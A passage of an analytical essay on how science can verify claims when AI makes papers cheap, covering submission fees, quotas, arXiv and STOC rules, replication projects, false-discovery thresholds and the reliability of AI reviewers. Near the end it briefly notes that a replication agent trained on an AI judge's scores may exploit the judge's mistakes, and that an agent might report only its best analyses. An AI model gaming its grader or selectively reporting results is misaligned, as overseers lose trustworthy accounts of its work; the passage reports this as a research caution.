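- Researchers know the quality of their own work, and the editor can't observe it.
- The cost of producing a paper of any given scope falls towards zero, while the cost of an hour of reviewing stays the same.
- Larger papers take more time to review, and better researchers are more willing to trade depth of review for scope.
- Reviewers care about the average contribution of their time, and they are a separate group from the authors.
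- The editor always chooses the best possible rule.

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewing does not get easier, given what AI reviewers can already do. Achim shows that better checking tools would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer, so the outcome depends on whether checking improves fast enough to make up for the lost signal. The first assumption may also fail for AI-produced papers, whose authors may not know whether the work is any good. The last assumption makes the model optimistic, because real editors make mistakes.

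The evidence supports only part of the argument. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found shows that one signal of quality has weakened, although complex prose is not quite the same as scope. The number of acceptances held steady until 2024, so the invitation figures don't yet show reviewers withdrawing. The model shows that a threshold exists but not where it is, so nobody knows whether peer review has reached it.

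A pivotal drug trial costs tens of millions of dollars, and AI has done little to reduce that, so a company's willingness to pay for one is still some evidence that it believes in the drug. The effort put into a paper is becoming weaker evidence of this kind. A trial also tests the drug directly, whereas a long paper can take a lot of work to write and still prove nothing.

### When a fee would help

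Achim finds that a fee can replace the lost signal if it rises with a paper's scope. In the example, imitation now earns a weak researcher 10 days of value for 4 days of work, a gain of 6. If a strong researcher would gain 15 days from the larger paper, an extra fee on that paper worth between 6 and 15 days would deter only the weak researcher. A flat fee can't do this, because authors pay it whichever kind of paper they submit. It may deter some people from submitting, but it doesn't help the editor tell the remaining papers apart.

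Existing submission fees are flat and small. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, examined 500 economics journals and found that 113 charged a fee, with a median of $143. Those 113 included 34 of the 50 highest-ranked journals but only one of the 50 lowest-ranked.

The FDA charges about $4.6 million for an application with clinical data, or roughly $590 for each of the 7,849 staff hours in an average new-drug review. By comparison, a $143 journal fee comes to less than $10 an hour if three reviewers spend five hours each on a paper. Journals seldom pass the money on to reviewers, and only 10 of the 500 reported paying them in any form.

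A journal that did pass it on could offer each referee

fee / (share of papers sent to review × reports per reviewed paper)

If half of the papers go to review and each gets three reports, a $143 fee would pay about $95 per report. Some experts would probably accept more invitations for that, and experiments that Achim cites found that reviewers respond to both money and social incentives. But the FDA used its fees to hire full-time drug reviewers, while most referees already have another job. Only a few dozen people in the world may be able to judge a specialized proof. Money could buy more of their time, but training more people would take years. The FDA is struggling to fill its vacancies even with fees to spend.

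Rejected papers also have somewhere else to go. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to satisfy the FDA, but an author whom one journal turns down can try the next. Fourie models this with a chain of up to five journals. If a share *r* of unsuccessful authors try again each time, the expected number of submissions per paper is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴

With *r* at 80%, each paper is submitted about 3.4 times, and with *r* at 50%, about 1.9 times. A fee that made authors give up sooner could therefore cut the total work considerably. But if authors avoided one journal's fee by submitting to a similar journal without one, reviewers as a group would have just as much to read.

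A company that spends $100,000 on finding one weakness in a signature scheme won't notice a flat fee of $143, but a researcher without a grant in a poor country might. Of the 500 journals, 88 offer waivers to authors in low-income countries. The fee would be a more serious obstacle to someone using AI to produce papers in bulk, since a thousand submissions would cost $143,000. But this works only if journals charge at submission. Many open-access journals charge only when they accept a paper, which does little to discourage speculative attempts because an author who expects rejection expects to pay nothing.

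### Limiting the number of papers

Journals, conferences and preprint servers have recently begun using submission quotas. The limits below, except STOC's, come from *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026).

| Where | Limit |
|---|---|
| arXiv, from October 2026 | Two papers a month per submitter |
| STOC 2027 | Five papers per author |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight new papers per author in 24 months |
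| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, from January 2027 | Three papers per author a year |

A quota makes authors choose which papers to submit. Suppose each author may submit five, and the quality of an author's papers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An author with only five papers submits them all, and their average quality is 0.5. Submitting the best five of ten raises the average to 0.73, and the best five of 50 raises it to 0.94. Under a quota, then, making papers easier to produce can improve what reviewers see instead of overwhelming them.

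This works only if authors can tell which of their papers are best. They are bad at estimating a paper's chance of acceptance. At one computer science conference that Lawford cites, the median author expected a 70% chance when the true rate was about 25%. They seem to be better at comparing their own papers. At a large machine learning conference, authors' rankings of their papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. But those authors understood what they had written, and someone who asked an AI system for 50 proofs and can't follow them has no good way to pick the best five.

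Lawford also works out when a quota beats a fee that leads to the same number of submissions. If everyone reacted equally to the fee, it would be better than a quota, because an author with an unusually good year could submit more. But a fee that one author ignores may stop another, in which case it selects authors by budget. In a simple version where each author has ten papers and may submit two, and average quality is the same across authors, the quota does better once sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% around its average. Researchers' budgets surely differ by more than that. A fee could still do better if the best researchers could also pay most easily.

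Submission fees exclude more authors when each author has more papers to submit. Suppose a fee deters three-quarters of authors twice as strongly as it deters the other quarter, and a journal can review an average of two papers per author. In Lawford's model, once each author has 16 papers to offer, the fee needed to keep submissions within the journal's capacity prices out the more easily deterred group entirely. The remaining quarter submit eight papers each.

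So far, quotas have not stopped submissions from growing. In October 2026, the first month of its cap of two papers per submitter, arXiv received 42,000 papers, more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason is that the cap affects few people. It allows 16 papers in eight months, and fewer than 0.5% of mathematics authors had even ten in the first eight months of 2026. It therefore can't offset growth that comes from many people each writing one or two more papers. Teams can also take turns submitting, because the limit doesn't apply to coauthors, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

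STOC, similarly, drew about 800 submissions to each of its two previous meetings, but its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November, despite a limit of five per author. Without the limits, submissions might have risen even more in both cases.

Quotas also exclude people, though not by wealth, and they restrict a researcher with six good results as much as one with six bad ones. 闻乐 reported that arXiv counts a paper against the monthly limit even if moderators reject it, because they have already spent time on it. This discourages careless submissions, but an honest author whose paper they wrongly reject loses half of that month's allowance.

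Since January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. The rule is meant to stop fraudulent papers and probably stops some, but it is hardest on people with no contacts in the field, including outsiders who might otherwise contribute with AI's help.

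### Deadlines for reviewers

The FDA's fees came with deadlines, and reviews became much faster, though researchers still dispute whether decisions made just before a deadline are less safe. Deadlines would work less well for journals. The FDA could hire staff to meet its goals, but a journal that gives volunteer reviewers less time can expect more of them to decline or to read less carefully. Reviewers might also hand the job to a chatbot. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) cites an analysis that found AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. Editors could also meet a deadline by rejecting more papers without reading them.

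Faster decisions would attract more submissions as well, because waiting is part of the price an author pays. In the simplest version of Fourie's model, the fee that balances submissions with reviewers' capacity is

1 − capacity − cost of waiting

Here capacity is a share of the reviews needed if every potential author submitted, and the fee and the loss from waiting are shares of what acceptance is worth. If reviewers can handle 60% of potential demand and authors lose 25% by waiting, a fee of 15% keeps submissions in line with capacity. If a deadline cuts the loss from waiting to 10%, the fee has to double to 30% or the queue will grow. With the deadline, rejected papers also reach the next journal sooner.

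These problems are smaller when checking doesn't depend on human effort. A proof checker is just as reliable close to a deadline, so a journal could safely promise a quick answer on whether a formal proof is valid. The journal should allow more time for people to judge whether the theorem matches the paper's claim.

### What authors must show before review

A filing standard can save more time than a deadline because it makes authors do some of the checking. The best standards are easy for the venue to apply, hard to satisfy with bad work, and closely related to whether the claim is true, but few meet all three conditions.

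In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began to require that survey papers, which summarize existing research, pass peer review before it posts them. AI had made it fast and easy to write papers without new results. Moderators can apply the rule quickly, but it shifts the work of judging these papers to journal reviewers, who are already short of time. Researchers who write good surveys also have to wait longer to share them.

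ArXiv has also begun to suspend authors for a year if their paper contains clear proof that nobody checked an AI system's output. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). The Next Web reported that a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 277 papers in early 2026, up from 1 of every 2,828 in 2023.

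The rule relies on a severe penalty to make people check their own work, as did the order that led Chinese drug companies to withdraw most of their pending applications in 2015. But Chinese inspectors could visit a hospital and find that its data were false, while a moderator can prove that a reference is fake but can rarely prove that an author never checked an argument. Even perfect enforcement would have caught only 1 in 277 of those biomedical papers, and software can remove fake references from a worthless paper. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

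STOC's new rules are meant to discourage people from submitting papers they don't understand. The conference's program committee says AI has made it much easier to write such papers on important problems. It now requires a video in which an author explains each paper. In the terms of Achim's model, the video restores a difference in effort, because someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't would first have to learn it. The conference also publishes submissions with their authors' names, which adds the risk of embarrassment.

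The video is a better signal than polished prose, at least until AI can coach authors to perform convincingly. But it tests the author's understanding, and a claim can be true even if the author doesn't understand it. An AI-produced proof that a computer has checked would be valid whoever submitted it. The rule makes more sense for proofs in ordinary prose, where reviewers need someone who can answer their questions.

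### Arguments that are cheaper to check

Ma proposes that authors supply a "blueprint" alongside each paper, a file that lists the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items and links them by relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". Authors usually know which evidence supports each claim and which assumptions it needs, but they turn this structure into prose, and every reviewer has to reconstruct it. People would still read the paper, while reviewers and AI systems could check the blueprint one link at a time.

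The idea comes from mathematics, where teams already split a long theorem into a map of small statements so that many people can work on a formal proof at once. Drug applications work similarly, since the FDA receives each patient's results and can redo the analysis.

A blueprint moves work from reviewers to authors. If an author spends ten hours writing one and it saves each careful reader two hours, it saves time overall only when more than five people use it. Most papers get two or three reviewers, so a blueprint might increase the total work on an ordinary paper. It could still be worthwhile because reviewers' time is scarcer than authors' time, and it saves more time if other scientists check the result before building on it. A journal could start by asking for blueprints only for the papers others are most likely to rely on.

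Ma acknowledges that dividing up an argument takes expert judgment and that good divisions differ between fields. The proposal covers only whether claims are valid, not whether they are new or important. A harder problem is that AI can write blueprints too. If they become easy to produce, requiring one won't deter people from submitting weak papers, and a tidy blueprint may make a bad argument look better than it is, as AI-polished prose does now.

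Even then, a specific false link is easier to find than a gap hidden in ten pages of text. But a reviewer can't tell from a blueprint whether the evidence is real. A blueprint may state correctly that an experiment would support a claim, even though nobody carried out the experiment as described. For the enzyme system that Claude found, a blueprint could separate what the DNA sequences establish from the guesses that biologists would still have to test in the laboratory.

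## Shared tests and proxy measures for scientific claims

A reviewer who reads a paper closely still can't tell whether its experiment would give the same result again. Someone has to repeat the experiment, which takes time and money. Drug developers save time and money by testing many drugs in one trial, or by measuring something that changes sooner than patients' health. Scientists have versions of both methods for checking claims.

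### Testing many claims under one protocol

In the social sciences, the closest equivalent of a platform trial is a replication project, in which many teams repeat published studies with new data under common rules. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed the study plans in advance, and the median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original. For 151 claims (55%), the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Giving each paper equal weight lowers the figure to 49%. The work took seven years, according to Hochstrasser's *Reproducibility isn’t everything* (2026).

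These teams shared rules but not control groups. Untreated participants in a study of memory cannot serve as controls in a study of voting, so each replication needed its own control group. Sharing controls can nearly halve the number of patients in a trial of five drugs, but studies cannot share them when their claims are about different things.

Automated laboratories come closer to a true platform. Shanehsazzadeh's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (2026) describes a test of proteins that two Anthropic models designed to bind to particular targets. Each design amounts to a claim that one protein will bind to another. Two contract laboratories made the proteins and measured binding without knowing which model had designed each one or how highly the model had ranked it.

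| Feature | Details |
|---|---|
| Claims tested | 1,320 designs for 15 targets |
| Protocol | A standard procedure at each laboratory |
| Shared controls | Known binders for most targets, and an unrelated protein for some |
| Claims that held up | 354 (27%), or 49% of the designs ranked first |
| Cost | A computing budget of $290,000 across all campaigns, plus laboratory fees |

The computing budget works out to about $820 for each design that bound. The controls made failures easier to interpret. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound, but a known binder did, so the problem was the designs, not the test. A shared test can also fail for every claim at once. A sixteenth target clumped under the test conditions, so Shanehsazzadeh had to exclude all 120 designs for it.

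The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Shanehsazzadeh set the rule for settling disagreements after both had reported, whereas a pivotal trial would need such a rule in advance. The timing made little difference here, because one laboratory alone had counted 336 binders.

Even automated laboratories can't test every candidate. Entrants in a 2024 competition submitted over 1,800 protein designs, and the organizers tested 601, according to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*. A positive result is evidence only of what the laboratory measured. Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, point out that most evaluations of designed proteins emphasize binding strength rather than biological function.

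AI researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are shared, fixed sets of problems. Organizers can keep the answers private, but each score still reveals something about the answers. Suppose a developer tries 100 equally good versions of a system, each with an even chance of solving any of 1,000 problems. If their scores vary independently, the best version will score about 4 percentage points above average by luck, and its lead will disappear on new problems. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a sealed test set stops being independent once developers use its results to guide revisions.

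### What the claims must have in common

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful replication, whereas binding means much the same thing for every protein. The 274-claim project applied thirteen definitions of success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded. Combining the two studies gave evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method.

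A fixed protocol matters because analysts make different choices even with the same data. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break's *Same Data, Divergent Results* (2026) summarizes a study in which more than 450 researchers reanalyzed the data behind 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original effect size. The average effect shrank from 0.73 standard deviations to 0.49.

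The protocol also has to cover the steps where problems arise. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 67 teams used a standard protocol to check 64 articles from one psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce the results in 58% of cases when they started from the authors' final data, but in only 28% when they started from the raw data, because they also had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude.

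AI can now run checks like these in bulk. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reran the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them or their appendices. A discrepancy may be trivial, and an accurate calculation doesn't show that a finding would hold in new data.

A shared test works for claims of the same kind, such as whether proteins bind or whether published code reproduces the published numbers. A theorem, a survey result and a new enzyme have no test in common, so a reviewer who scores all three out of ten is giving an opinion.

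### Limiting false discoveries in a stream of claims

When a laboratory tests thousands of claims, many will pass by luck. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidate drugs of which 1% worked, about 76% of the drugs that passed one trial were ineffective. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted claims that are false. Reducing it to 10% in that example would require a significance threshold of about 0.09% instead of 2.5%, and each trial would need about twice as many patients to keep its power at 80%.

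That calculation uses the base rate, which nobody knows for a new stream of AI-generated claims. Some methods don't need it. One gives each claim a small allowance, with all the allowances adding up to the target rate, and sets

threshold for claim *t* = allowance for claim *t* × (1 + number of claims accepted so far)

For a target of 10%, the allowance could be 10%/(*t* × (*t* + 1)). In the table below, the p-value is the probability that a false claim would do at least as well by luck.

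| Claim | Allowance | Accepted so far | Threshold | p-value | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0 | 5.00% | 0.30% | Yes |
| 2 | 1.67% | 1 | 3.33% | 3.00% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.83% | 2 | 2.50% | 40.00% | No |
| 4 | 0.50% | 2 | 1.50% | 1.20% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.33% | 3 | 1.33% | 2.00% | No |
| 6 | 0.24% | 3 | 0.95% | 0.08% | Yes |

A fixed 5% threshold would also have accepted claim 5. The allowances alone would have accepted only claims 1 and 6. Each acceptance loosens the next threshold because a longer list of accepted claims can contain more false ones without exceeding 10%. If the tests are independent, the method keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10% however many claims arrive. The allowances in this example shrink so fast that later claims would need extremely strong evidence. Practical versions therefore shrink them more slowly or restore some after each success.

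For this to work, the laboratory has to record every test. If an AI agent runs 1,000 analyses and reports only the best five, the thresholds will be far too lenient.

An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one kind of claim. If a laboratory accepts 90 true claims about chemistry and 10 false ones about psychology, only 10% of its accepted claims are false, but all the accepted psychology claims are false. A research group could also submit obvious truths to loosen the threshold for its riskier claims. Calculating thresholds separately for each kind of claim and each submitter would prevent much of this.

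### Measures that stand in for truth

Journals, funders and AI developers can't test every claim, so they rely on quicker measures such as review scores. Like surrogate endpoints, these measures need checking against later results.

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, ran a public competition to predict which claims would replicate. Teams used automated methods to give each claim a score from 0 to 1, and the organizers compared the scores with the results of replications. In the first round, no team beat a constant score of 0.5. In the third, 8 of 15 teams did, according to Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Of the claims that teams rated in their top fifth, about 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those in their bottom fifth.

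These figures are somewhat inflated because they use each team's best method, which the organizers could identify only after seeing the results. The third round also covered just 41 claims. The predictions could help researchers choose which claims to test, but about four in ten of the top-rated claims failed, so a high score can't replace a test.

AI reviewers can match human accuracy while making different mistakes. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) compared an AI reviewer's verdicts with a machine learning conference's decisions. The AI reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier experiment at another conference. But the AI reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of rejected papers, compared with 17% for the humans, who wrongly rejected a far larger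 share of accepted papers.

This difference matters when most papers are weak. If 100 of 1,000 papers were good, the AI reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 weak ones. Human reviewers would accept 48 good papers and 153 weak ones. Only 15% of the papers the AI reviewer accepted would be good, compared with 24% of those the humans accepted. The AI reviewer uses a model whose training data ended before 2025, so newer models may do better. But even perfect agreement with a conference's decisions would not show that a paper's findings are true.

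Developers still use automated reviewers to grade AI-written papers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a research agent that checks its manuscripts with simulated peer review and revises them. Separate automated reviewers accepted a high share of the finished papers. Since language models often make the same mistakes, their acceptance is weak evidence that the findings are right.

AI systems that judge ideas have similar problems. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. AI judges agreed with them only weakly. Closer agreement would still be weak evidence that the AI judged well, because the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews overemphasize technical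 validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a medical study in which AI judges passed 89% to 100% of answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, AI judges did little better than chance at detecting that someone had removed a fact from a clinical note. A developer who uses such a judge's scores to choose between versions of a note-writing system may choose one that leaves out more facts.

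Computer scores for protein designs have been more reliable. Shanehsazzadeh measured how close the real binders came to the top of each ranked list, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1. Ranking by the computer scores got 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Researchers had been able to check the scores against 3,532 earlier designs with known results. But among the binders, a higher score was only weakly associated with tighter binding (a correlation of 0.16), and the scores were little help in predicting the targets for which nearly every design failed.

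### AI-generated ideas before and after testing

Expert opinion is also a proxy, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts can judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, experts had scored 24 ideas from an AI agent and 19 from human researchers, all for new ways of prompting language models. Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A group of 58 experts then scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

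| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

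Before the work began, reviewers often assumed a method would succeed. Afterwards they could see its results and notice that comparisons were missing or that it needed a lot of computing power. One AI-generated idea required a dataset that did not exist. Some AI-generated ideas originally included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Leaving those ideas out did not change the main result.

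The early scores barely predicted the later ones. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. But the AI ideas' clear lead in the early scores did not carry over to the results, which is a serious failure for a surrogate measure.

The study covered one narrow field, and its final scores were still opinions, though better informed. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so scores for ideas from current models may fall less. The model's age does not explain why experts also struggled to predict which human ideas would do well.

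### What provisional acceptance would need

Since quick measures are unreliable, a claim that passes one could get a temporary status, like a drug with accelerated approval. The closest equivalent in science today is the preprint, but nobody has to test its claims, and it can stay online indefinitely.

A provisional label would have to state which measure the claim had passed and what result would confirm or refute it. The authors would also have to register a confirmatory test with a completion date. Journals already have a suitable format, the registered report, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone knows the results. The *Submissions* page of Replication Research, a journal that specializes in repeat studies, lists registered reports among its accepted formats.

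Someone would have to pay for the test before the claim got its label. Authors, like drug companies, have little reason to hurry a test that might refute their claims. The FDA has struggled to get companies to finish confirmatory trials on time, even though it can withdraw a drug's approval.

Testing every claim would cost too much. Suppose 1,000 claims a year receive the label, a test costs $10,000, and other researchers rely heavily on 50 of the claims. A charge of $500 per claim would pay for testing those 50. The other 950 would lose their provisional status on the due date and count as untested. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated systems can generate a paper for as little as $15, so a $500 charge would also discourage bulk submissions. Researchers without grants would need waivers.

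AI may make some confirmatory tests cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) presents an agent that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks kept out of its training. An AI judge graded the agent's work, and its grades agreed with human assessments. But the agent was trained on that judge's scores, so it may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A confirmatory test would need a separate check of the agent's work.

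Withdrawal is the hardest part to copy, because no one can stop scientists from using a refuted claim. A retraction puts a notice on the original paper, but papers that relied on it usually stay unchanged. A better system would record which earlier claims each new one depends on, perhaps using the blueprints that Ma proposed. If a claim failed its test, every claim that depended on it would become provisional again until its authors showed that it held without the failed one. Libraries of machine-checked proofs already work roughly like this, since a proof fails the check if someone removes a theorem it uses.

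### Whether science can tolerate unverified claims

Science may not need a system this strict. An ineffective drug can harm patients directly, whereas a false paper often only wastes other researchers' time. Publishing early lets more people look for faults, and a field that published only safe claims would miss some good ideas. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that people must agree on an acceptable replication rate before they can call one low.

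But this tolerance depends on people having time to find errors before much other work relies on them. Kong and colleagues describe an AI system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. At that rate, the system would write 274 papers, one for each claim in the seven-year replication project, in 26 days. Kong and colleagues also warn that early errors can grow in later steps, especially when AI systems don't keep track of the evidence. The University of Chicago describes a platform, Agent4Science, on which AI agents critique and build on one another's work while people direct them.

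Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several earlier findings. If it depends on five, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If each has a 55% chance, that falls to 5%.

AI agents can recheck some findings as quickly as they build on them, for example by rerunning code or checking a formal proof. A provisional label would add little to these findings. It would be more useful for findings that are easy to build on but slow to test, such as the result of a two-year study of schoolchildren. Developers could program agents to treat such a finding as an assumption, and to stop relying on it if its confirmatory test failed or never took place.
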